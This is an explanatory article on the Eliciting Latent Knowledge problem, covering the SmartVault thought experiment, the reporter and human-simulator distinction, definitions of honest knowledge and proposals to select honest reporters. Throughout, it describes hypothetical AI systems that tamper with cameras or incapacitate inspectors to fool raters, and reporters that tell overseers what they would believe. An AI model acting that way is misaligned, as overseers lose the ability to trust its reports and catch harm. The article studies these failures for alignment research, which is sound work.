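# Eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems: the reporter problem and proposals to penalise internal changes

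## The predictor, the reporter and the vault example

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A system that learns to predict the world may come to represent facts that the people judging its output cannot see. The problem is to train a component that states those facts truthfully when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded. Their main example is a vault that guards a diamond.

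### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner trains an AI system to operate them. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and runs the one whose forecast footage has the highest predicted rating.

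Nobody has to understand the actions for this to work, which is both the appeal of the design and its problem. Some action sequences are simple enough to follow, but many are far too complicated, and a few of those lose the diamond while the camera still appears to show it in place. For example, a thief might swap in a fake or put a screen in front of the camera that shows an untouched room. The predicted footage looks fine, the raters approve, and the search scores the sequence as highly as one that protects the diamond, and may even score it higher. Christiano had argued in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, that a staged picture can look much better than any future the system could bring about, so a search for good-looking footage ends in staging.

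The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but refuse to rely on it. Extra sensors may stop helping once the plans are sophisticated enough, and they see something unstable in people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A human inspector who walks into the vault counts as one more sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. The owner could also avoid systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will probably build them anyway.

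The proposed solution relies on the predictor forecasting the footage correctly. To predict that the video will still show a diamond after a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the predictor must somehow account for the screen. The information that would change the raters' minds is therefore already inside the system, though it never appears in the video. This is the latent knowledge of the title. If evaluators could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer that the predictor's internal workings support, they could reject every plan that gets a "no" without finding out how the trick worked.

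### The reporter

A predictor of this kind would be a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations. The activations on a given input make up the predictor's state on that input. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are over a set of examples. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The predictor's loss measures how much its forecasts differ from the footage the camera recorded.

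Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what will happen and then turning the result into a video, though they admit that real networks may not divide so neatly. The reporter is a second "head" on the same network. It shares all the computation of the first step, but it answers questions instead of producing a video. Because it reads the predictor's state directly, the reporter might have information that a person watching the video lacks.

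The reporter also needs training examples, and the supply is limited. Evaluators cannot correctly label the cases that matter most, those with tampering they fail to notice, but they can label easy cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests letting a weak AI run the vault. A person can follow its every move from the video and the list of actions, and its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough to be obvious. People answer questions about those episodes with confidence, and gradient descent fits the reporter to their answers. The hope is that a reporter which answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones from the predictor's state. But it might instead have learnt to say what a human would believe after seeing the footage, which gives the same answers on every easy case.

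One can also change what training rewards. A regulariser is a term added to the loss that penalises some property of a model other than its wrong answers:

total loss = loss on the questions + penalty

Weight decay, a common regulariser, penalises a model for having large parameters. If two reporters answer every training question equally well, the left-hand term is the same for both, and minimising the total favours the one with the smaller penalty. Ordinary machine learning already relies on this. A finite set of examples can't rule out a reporter that behaves perfectly unless the year is 2022, in which case it answers "banana" to everything, but Christiano and colleagues assume that realistic regularisation removes such reporters. It is much harder to determine whether some regulariser also removes a reporter that repeats human mistakes.

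### Two Bayes nets

To give a concrete picture of what goes on inside the predictor, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes the deliberately simple assumption that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain facts. Each fact is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second depends on the first. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the footage so far and the proposed actions, infers the rest of its net, and reads off the probabilities for the footage to come.

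Three nodes are enough to show where the danger lies (the numbers that follow are only an illustration). Let S stand for "a screen covers the camera", D for "the diamond is in the room" and V for "the camera shows a diamond", and let V hold whenever S or D does. Suppose the diamond stays in the room with probability 0.1 if there is a screen and 0.99 if there is none. From the proposed actions, the predictor puts the chance of a screen at 0.9. Then

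P(V) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

P(D) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.189

The forecast video shows a diamond almost for certain, while another node of the same net gives the diamond a chance of about 19%. Now take a human evaluator who has the same net but cannot make sense of the actions, and who therefore treats a screen as a one-in-a-thousand event. After watching the footage this evaluator arrives at

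P(D | V) = (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.99) / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.999

A reporter that reads the predictor's node should report that the diamond is probably gone, but one that works out the evaluator's opinion will report that it is safe.

In this toy case the two nets share their nodes and differ in a single probability, but Christiano and colleagues assume that the human and the predictor reason with different Bayes nets, whose nodes need not match at all. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the mapping from one model of the world to the other as the core difficulty.

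"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor does inference in a tidy Bayes net, but says that a real predictor will probably mix rough heuristics, several kinds of model and algorithms nobody has thought of. It defends the assumption as neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and argues that a messy predictor will probably do something like this inference in at least some of its parts. A training strategy that fails in the clean case would therefore be hard to trust in the messy one. Messiness might still change the scale at which a strategy starts to fail. The paper gives the caricature of a method that copes with Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters and so happens to work until a realistic system has a trillion.

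### Builder and breaker

The argument then proceeds as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans answer questions. The builder says what the intended reporter would do in that case, and the breaker replies with a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then challenge the breaker's story by asking for more detail until it contradicts itself or it becomes clear that training would pick the good reporter. If the story holds up, that single case rules out the strategy, however unlikely the case is, and the builder has to find another strategy.

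The builder's method must be competitive, meaning that it needs only a little more computation than training the same system without it. The breaker must show a case where the system gives a clearly wrong answer to a clear question, even though it has the right answer available. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a fair example, but a thief who replaces it atom by atom over many years is not, because people could argue about whether the diamond is still there. Both players may argue informally as long as they could fill in the details on request.

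A breaker's failure story sometimes turns out to be impossible. *My research methodology* describes a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand, and a failure story in which the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. That story fails because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a scene that contains the computer itself. But the same difficulty returns if the AI's model is merely stranger or lower-level than the human one, and Christiano judged that this weaker story could really happen.

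Most engineering accepts a lower standard than this. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. Christiano and colleagues have at least two. First, they fear that a technique that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it, so they want one that works however far developers scale the models up. Second, they find the worst case convenient for research, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and they can reject a proposal on paper in the time it would take to write the code for an experiment.

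A failure in the worst case need not happen in any real one. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges in its opening lines that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Perhaps a reporter that learns from easy questions generalises well, and the predictor with the awkward Bayes net never occurs. Elsewhere, Alignment Research Center says its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. A commenter under Christiano's essay described a milder standard, which is to try hard to think of ways a scheme could fail and accept it if failure still does not look like the most likely outcome. Christiano's standard asks for no plausible failure at all, though he replied that plausibility is a matter of degree and that he saw no need to draw the line firmly.

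The objection seems right that a counterexample doesn't show how often a strategy would fail. It shows only that nobody yet has an argument for trusting the strategy with every predictor training might produce. For someone choosing a method for next year's system, the failure rate may matter more. But the objection does little to show that working with counterexamples is inconvenient, and anyone who expects experiments to settle the matter still has to explain why results from systems people can check should carry over to systems they cannot. Christiano was also unsure of success, putting the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

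### The contest of early 2022

ARC opened the game to outsiders in January and February 2022. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample published so far, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 197 proposals came in. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that the breaker had to assume something new about the world. It did not mean that the strategy worked, and ARC published counterexamples to all the main families of entries. (ARC itself has since turned to explaining mechanically why neural networks behave as they do, a programme to which Christiano, in *returning to arc* (2026), gives about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals.)

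ARC also told entrants in the contest rules that it suspected better training data would not be enough, and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box" by adding a term to the loss that depends on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. Such a term can depend on how large the reporter is, how long it computes, which parts of the predictor's state it reads, or how far that state must move before an answer changes. For any of these to help, honest reporters must differ from dishonest ones in a way that a penalty can measure, even when both give the same answers throughout training.

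## What it means to report what a predictor knows

Judging whether a penalty favours honest reporters requires first saying what an honest reporter would report. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to have one until somebody solves the problem. They work instead from unambiguous failures.

### Knowing better

The breaker needs a plainly wrong answer from a model that understands the question and knows better, and each of these conditions has a rough test. A model understands the question if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that might clarify the words. An answer is plainly wrong if the question concerns something concrete that people easily grasp and the situation is a central example of it. A model most likely knows better if it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that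 the event did not happen.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the reporter says the diamond is still in the room. A system that can predict how people use "diamond" and "still in the room" understands the question. The answer is wrong on any reading, because the real diamond is in the thief's bag. If the predictor forecast footage of a diamond, it knows the answer is wrong, because a theft without a fake would have left an empty pedestal on camera.

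A harder case is a chair that an intruder replaces one small piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People could reasonably argue either way about whether it is still the same chair. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the question of why it looks the same has a clear answer. Somebody chose matching pieces, so it would be false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They treat a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch in much the same way. People may debate whether it is really a strawberry, but not whether it descends from a plant that was growing before the AI did anything.

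For disputes about whether a model "really knew" something, they give a longer checklist. The fact in question (here, the swap) has to matter for the predictor's loss. Some feature of the predictor's computation has to reliably correlate with that fact, and the correlation has to be part of why the loss is low. On the particular input, the forecast should also fit the footage better than it would have if the reporter's wrong answer had been right.

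The list is meant as strong evidence of knowledge when every item holds, not as a set of necessary conditions. A flawless fake fails the last item even if the predictor knows about the swap, because the camera would have shown the same thing if the diamond had stayed, so the forecast would have been equally accurate. Evidence that the predictor knows about the swap would have to come from other inputs, such as episodes in which the same feature helped it forecast clumsier fakes.

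### Tracking the truth

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes relating the problem to philosophy, tries out a definition of knowledge by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Someone knows a proposition p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. they believe p;
3. if p were not true, they would not believe it;
4. if p were true, they would believe it.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence, and a belief tracks the truth if it meets both. The word "would" in these conditions is difficult to interpret. Nozick read it counterfactually, asking whether the belief would have changed if p had been false.

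Demski objects to the counterfactual reading with the example of a row of dominoes. The predictor sees somebody push the first one and knows that nothing will interfere, so surely it knows that the last one will fall. But suppose somebody held up the last domino. The predictor would still have seen only the push, so it would still expect the fall. Its belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition, and the counterfactual reading implies that it didn't know the last domino would fall even in the original case.

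Demski therefore prefers conditional probabilities, which ask how often the belief accompanies the fact across the situations that actually arise. Some invented numbers show the difference. Say that somebody pushes the first domino in half of all trials, that the last one then falls 99% of the time, and that it never falls without a push. The predictor expects a fall whenever it sees a push. Then

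P(expects a fall | the last domino falls) = 1

P(expects a fall | the last domino stands) = 0.005 / 0.505 ≈ 0.01

By this measure the predictor tracks the truth almost perfectly.

Philosophers have long discussed this problem, usually with the example of a person who drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will reach the basement. Melchior (2021) argues that allowing backtracking counterfactuals, such as "if the last domino had not fallen, that would have been because nobody pushed the first", doesn't rescue Nozick's account, because with or without them some beliefs formed by induction pass the test and others fail it. Sherrilyn Roush had already rebuilt truth-tracking on conditional probabilities, in a book that tries to repair several alleged defects of Nozick's account. According to *Tracking Truth*, Arló-Costa's (2006) review of the book, one of these defects is that a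 person can know some things without knowing what follows from them logically.

Evaluators cannot apply all of Nozick's conditions to a reporter. They have no independent way to check whether p is true, and they are still trying to find out what the predictor believes. Demski keeps only the two tracking conditions and merges them into one, a high correlation between X and "the reporter says X". People can rely on the reporter if and only if that correlation holds. Demski warns that a high correlation on the training examples is not the same as a high correlation once the system is running.

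### Translating through a shared description

Evaluators still have to judge whether X is the case, and they can rely only on their own beliefs. In Demski's example, Alice can't compare Bob's beliefs directly with reality, only with her own beliefs, and to do that she has to translate his. If Bob says that the door is on the left and Alice is facing him, the same door is on her right. They can avoid the confusion by saying "west", which means the same thing whichever way they face. Demski calls "left" first-person language and "west" third-person language. A predictor that has learnt only to forecast its own sensor readings has an extreme first-person perspective, and the reporter has to translate it into terms that people share.

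The formal version of a third-person description is a set of events with a probability distribution over them. Some of the events are things that people have words for, and others concern the computation inside the predictor. The translated answer to a question about an event E is then

P(E | the predictor's state)

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, numbered 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. Event A happens if the rightmost digit is 1, B if the middle digit is 1, and C if the leftmost digit is 1. The actual world is number 5, or 101, so A and C happen and B does not. Agent 1 can observe only A and B, and Agent 2 only B and C.

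Agent 1 sees that A has happened and B has not. Only worlds 1 and 5 fit this, and each gets probability 1/2. To put this in agent 2's terms, we add up the probabilities of the worlds in which each of agent 2's events happens. B happens in neither world, so its probability is 0. C happens in world 5 but not in world 1, so its probability is 1/2. Agent 2 sees that B has not happened and that C has, and concludes that agent 1 knows about B but not about C.

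Translating agent 2's version of agent 1's beliefs back doesn't recover the original beliefs. Agent 2's version rules out B and gives C a probability of 1/2, and four worlds fit that description.

| World | Binary (C, B, A) | Agent 1's beliefs | After translation to agent 2 and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 001 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1/4 |
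| 5 | 101 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 was certain of A, but after the round trip the probability of A is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, because agent 2's terms cannot express A.

The example is closer to the vault if agent 2 is the human evaluator and has a word for A but no sensor that registers it. From B and C alone, the evaluator can narrow the possibilities only to worlds 4 and 5, and so gives A a probability of 1/2. A reporter that reads agent 1's state and translates it through the shared description gives A a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator, because it maps the predictor's variables onto human concepts. A human simulator instead reports what a person would believe after seeing the predicted observations, which here is a probability of 1/2.

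Demski finds this account of translation plausible as a target but not as a method. A usable description would have to cover worlds made of things no human has thought of, and would already have to specify how likely "the diamond is in the room" is in each of them, which presupposes a solution to the translation problem. Using unlimited reasoning power to apply the description could also yield consequences of the predictor's information that the predictor never reached, whereas the reporter is only supposed to pass on what the predictor knows.

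Demski also considers using the human's own probabilities as the shared description. The reporter would then answer as a person would after thinking for as long as they liked about everything inside the predictor. If an argument showed that some other reporter did better, that person would find it and adopt the other reporter's answer, so no one could rationally prefer a different answer. However, the answer is impossible to compute, and Demski calls the proposal "a bit absurd".

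### Honest answers and true answers

A correlation with the facts is still not quite what the problem calls for. A predictor can be mistaken, and a reporter that passes on the mistake has done its job. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the distinction precise with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets whose arrows stand for causes, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. One diagram describes how the environment really works, and another describes the agent's own model of it. For a question about a variable Y:

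- the answer y is truthful if Y = y in the world;
- the answer y is honest if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′, where P is the probability under the agent's own model and o is what the agent observes.

An honest answer is the agent's best guess. An agent is honest only if all its answers are honest, including those it gives in conditions unlike its training.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside, the referee believes them and gives it. The call is honest but not truthful, and nobody with the same information could have done better. In a second case, the linesmen are always right, but the referee thinks they took bribes and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest, but the error comes from the referee's model rather than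 the evidence.

Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. True answers are therefore a reasonable stand-in for honest ones when the predictor is very good and well informed. They also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent.

The definition has an awkward consequence when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the predictor gives the diamond a 40% chance of being in the vault, a 30% chance of being in the thief's bag and a 30% chance of being abroad. The honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "in the vault", because no other single place is as likely, but the honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is "no". An owner who asked only the first question might well approve the plan. Probabilities seem more useful for guarding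 a vault, but Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses partly because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. They accept that other readings of a question would need other definitions.

They also make the larger assumption that the agent's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. They acknowledge that this leaves out questions about variables that match nothing in the agent's model, where it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

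### When the concepts don't match

In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's ontology and the human one. The standard example comes from *Ontology identification*, a reference article that describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks easy to define, since diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms.

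Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI's model represents a carbon atom as a symbol of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write a rule that identifies diamond by counting every 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s, and the rule works. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no symbols of type 6, so the rule finds no diamond. A person would recognise that a carbon atom's nucleus has six protons and rewrite the rule accordingly, but according to the article, there is no known general formula for repairing the rule when the model changes. Some repairs also require a new decision. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the programmers never said whether it should count.

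This can happen without any new discovery in physics. The article expects an AI to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of.

Some mismatches are easy to resolve. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with one variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The direct translator can go through the points, find the diamond, and check which of the human's values includes that point.

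"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes neat physical examples like this as useful to reason with but not very likely. A predictor might instead forecast society from principles that never mention what any individual believes. The paper's main concern is mismatches so messy that people can't recognise the predictor's variables as concepts at all. Even then, it says, the direct translator should in effect combine two correspondences, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to human concepts. But it offers no precise way to specify the resulting translation, or even to show that it exists.

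Sometimes the human concept is faulty. For example, people might blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, and someone asks the reporter whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues think the answer should intuitively be "yes", since something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner had targeted the guests instead, the answer should be "no", even though the guests would have fallen ill in the same way. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, because the concept is too vague.

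### Interpretation or truth

A logician might object that truth is the wrong standard for a reporter, because whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to. The reporter can be thought of as having a dictionary that assigns each human word to some part of the predictor's state. Training selects a dictionary that makes the human labels true, but this need not be the right dictionary. If diamonds and eggs happen to occur together in the training examples, a dictionary that assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs will fit the labels just as well. The larger the predictor, the more likely it is that some scrambled dictionary fits. Truth of this sort is easy to achieve, since by Gödel's completeness theorem any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

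On this view, requiring the reporter to be right about the vault doesn't help either. Such a reporter would need to check the predictor's conclusions as well as translate them, which amounts to automating science. It would also hide the predictor's beliefs wherever they were mistaken. People need those beliefs, right or wrong, under the intended interpretation. Recovering them is more like reading hieroglyphs without the Rosetta Stone, and the natural remedy is to study the network's parts and how they arose during training.

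The objection seems right about the goal, since Friedl and colleagues already define honesty by the agent's own model, not by the facts. But truth is still relevant, because it may identify the intended interpretation. Demski suggests that a belief X means an event Y to the extent that X tracks the truth of Y. By that standard, the egg dictionary is wrong as soon as there is a diamond without an egg. The checklist of Christiano and colleagues supports the same reply, since it requires a feature's correlation with the fact to help explain the predictor's low loss. The egg variable lowers the loss by improving forecasts of eggs, and it doesn't improve forecasts of diamonds once eggs and diamonds stop occurring together. So the predictor's success provides evidence about meaning that the human labels do not.

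This reply explains what would make an interpretation correct, but it gives evaluators little help in finding one. Tracking is a matter of degree, and Demski concedes that it associates each statement with a cloud of probabilities rather than a specific meaning. A worse difficulty arises when the footage includes people. A variable for "the guard will believe that the diamond is safe" also improves the forecasts, because a guard who believes this won't raise the alarm. In every easy case, this variable agrees with the one for the diamond. To tell the two apart, evaluators need examples where people are wrong about the diamond, and those are the hardest for people to label.

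## Why correct answers in training do not select an honest reporter

A reporter that tracks what people believe about the diamond will pass any test that people can mark. Writing out this reporter (the human simulator) and an honest one (the direct translator) as procedures helps show exactly where they differ.

### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose again that the predictor and the human evaluator each reason with a Bayes net. Let s be the predictor's state, and let x stand for everything the evaluator gets to see, which is the footage so far, the proposed actions and the forecast footage. The human's net has nodes h₁, h₂ and so on, one of which might be the location of the diamond. To answer a question q, a person consults the nodes that bear on it. Call this step A. The two reporters are then

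direct translator: answer = A(q, f₁(s), f₂(s), …)

human simulator: answer = A(q, I(x))

Each function f computes the value of one human node from the relevant predictor nodes. I is human inference, which assigns values to all the human nodes using only x. Both reporters read the predictor's state, but the simulator uses only the parts that represent x.

The table below runs both on the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

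| Episode | Used in training? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a screen with visible edges and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds old footage to the camera and takes the diamond | No | (none) | No | Yes |

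In the open theft, the translator reads from s that the diamond is in the thief's bag, and the simulator predicts that anyone who sees the empty pedestal will think the diamond is gone. If each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, both reporters have a training loss of 0, and ten thousand more episodes of the same kinds would not change that. They disagree only about the theft hidden by old footage, which nobody labelled and which a human labeller would have marked "yes".

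The difference between a direct translator and a human simulator doesn't depend on loose words like "diamond". Christiano and colleagues also set the problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects, including a five-cell object that moves diagonally. A direct translator looks for that object among the cells. A human simulator computes the counts and infers which objects would explain them, so it gives the same answer for any two arrangements of cells that produce the same counts.

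A vault whose reporter is a human simulator is no safer than one with no reporter, because the search over action sequences still favours plans that fool people. Training did not include episodes in which people were fooled.

It isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. One worry is that a predictor that forecasts footage of people already contains a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A reporter could also learn to model people from scratch, and a method that only prevented reuse would not prevent this.

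### Mistakes in the labels

The tie holds only if the labels are perfect. Suppose people label N episodes and get k of them wrong, in ways that follow from how people reason. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and the translator does not, so their average losses are

direct translator: k / N

human simulator: 0

Now add a penalty R that is smaller for the translator. Training prefers the translator only if

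R(simulator) − R(translator) > k / N

Christiano and colleagues call the left-hand side a margin of error. A penalty that favours honesty can outweigh a few mistaken labels, but without such a penalty, a single mistake is enough to favour the simulator.

They suggest several ways to keep k small. One is to stop rewarding exact imitation. Training could generate an alternative answer for each question and penalise the reporter only when a person finds its answer unambiguously worse, so an honest reporter would not be penalised for failing to match arbitrary habits in how people answer. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong. People who became unsure would then give no label, which does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. A third is to look for the few episodes that most push the reporter towards simulation, and to relabel them carefully or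 drop them. The standard is demanding, since producing a billion labels without an error requires an error rate below one in a billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, was more worried about mistakes in the labels. He expected a sufficiently powerful learner to model the person entering the labels, because that person's judgments actually determine them. Christiano and colleagues set the issue aside because even perfect labels would fit both reporters equally well, so removing every mistake would not settle which one training selects.

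### Tricks labelled by the person who played them

The most direct way to break it is to find episodes that fool observers but have correct labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to tamper with the camera. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator labels the example "tampered". A reporter that simulates the observer gets this wrong, while a direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor detected what the operator did.

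The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which uses only human concepts but checks all one hundred weaknesses and so finds number 9. Some conclusions that follow from the human net are out of reach for any computer (the operator might have encrypted a message, for example), so the breaker asks only for the best inference the reporter can manage. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough. If the predictor correctly forecast innocent-looking footage, it must have found the weakness that the operator used, so the reporter can find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also answers wrongly. In both cases, the operator's labels don't favour the direct translator over the simulator.

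An honest reporter and one that predicts how the operator would label the episode give different answers when the vault exploits something no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. People could not discover this effect by reasoning with human concepts, however long they tried. A person who had triggered it would probably have done so by chance and been as surprised as anyone watching, so the reporter that predicts the operator's label answers that all is well.

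### AI assistance that extends human understanding

If the problem is that people know too little, AI could help them learn more. Several proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, try to do this safely by splitting a hard task into parts small enough for people to judge themselves. Christiano and colleagues grant that these methods work as well as anyone could hope. This is generous, since *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen system is 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and less often as the gap widens. If the methods do work that well, better-informed operators could play tricks that lie outside the original human net, and the patient simulator would mislabel them.

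The counterexample is that gradient descent may need less computation than science to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent arrived at the predictor's net because that net forecasts footage well, whereas people extend their own net through changes they understand, such as new hypotheses and experiments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. Assisted science may therefore use up all the computation available to a competitive method before it catches up with the predictor. In that case, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people this computation can produce will match every label but miss any tampering that relies on what those people never learnt.

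This counterexample seems less secure than the one about the patient simulator, because it depends on a comparison of speed and complexity that nobody has made. Christiano and colleagues allow that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Alignment Research Center also concedes that the simulator, which imitates the end of a long process in which AI helps people train AI that helps people again, might be too slow or complex for training to select, or might simply answer every question correctly. But a builder who wanted to rely on this would have to explain why the simulator is so complex, and why that complexity matters for fitting the training labels.

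### Humans who adopt the best learned model

People might also let gradient descent do the learning and take over the result. A speculative method called imitative generalization does this in steps:

1. It considers possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
2. It trains a model to predict how a person, with AI help, would forecast footage after making a given change.
3. It searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty on changes that people find implausible.

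The search can use as much computation as the predictor's training did, so it should close the gap between science and gradient descent. An operator who has adopted the new net could then use it to devise tricks and label them.

For this to work, the new net must still contain the old concepts. Ideally, the search adds an account of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, called an ontology mismatch, the net that forecasts best has no nodes for these concepts. It might also keep the names but attach them to something else, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then forecast the footage very well but still be unable to label anything except the footage. Training the predictor to use human concepts from the start would avoid the mismatch, but it might worsen the forecasts and so make the method uncompetitive.

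Christiano and colleagues think people could still make progress despite this. They compare the problem to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a program that renders the result as video. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the running code, people might match its parts to ordinary objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But there is no general account of how to recognise the right match in an arbitrary net. Training needs a loss function that rewards that match, and a search guided only by labelled examples can end in a human simulator again.

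Entrants to the 2022 contest proposed other sources of data, and Alignment Research Center objected to each. Simulated worlds would come with true labels, but a simulation realistic enough to train a competitive predictor is prohibitively hard to build, and a reporter that is honest in simulation may not stay honest outside it. Hiding random parts of the footage would make it harder to simulate a human's answers, but a human simulator could guess the hidden parts and answer accordingly. Rewarding a reporter for helping people to predict future footage would favour a human simulator, because its answers describe a world that works as people expect, so people who reason from them forecast well.

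### Extrapolating across better evaluators

A more ambitious group of entries used the improvement in evaluators' answers as training data. Let H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on be evaluators who each work more carefully, or investigate for longer, than the one before, and suppose that their judgements eventually become correct. Developers train a reporter on the answers of H(1) to H(N) and hope that it will continue the trend to the truth, or at least to the answers of H(K) for some enormous K.

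The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter may learn H(M) for some M only a little larger than N. H(M) is right about everything the training evaluators got right. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, training gives no extra reward for translating, and the reporter will not report tampering that fools H(M).

One possible repair is to tag every training answer with the number n of the evaluator who gave it. The reporter must then copy the mistakes of H(1) when the tag is 1 and make fewer mistakes when the tag is 10, so no single H(M) fits the data. The reporter has to learn a rule from n to H(n), and people can later ask for the answer with tag 1,000,000. But the simplest such rule is probably a model of the process that produced the training answers, and that process never produced one with tag 1,000,000. If the likeliest explanation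 for that tag is an accident, we have no reason to expect the reporter to answer truthfully.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested tagging on small language models. They trained one model on political articles that each followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the profile in each prompt. They then asked it for "unbiased" articles, a tag that did not appear in training. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without tags and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled tags. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the tags prevented only part of the drop.

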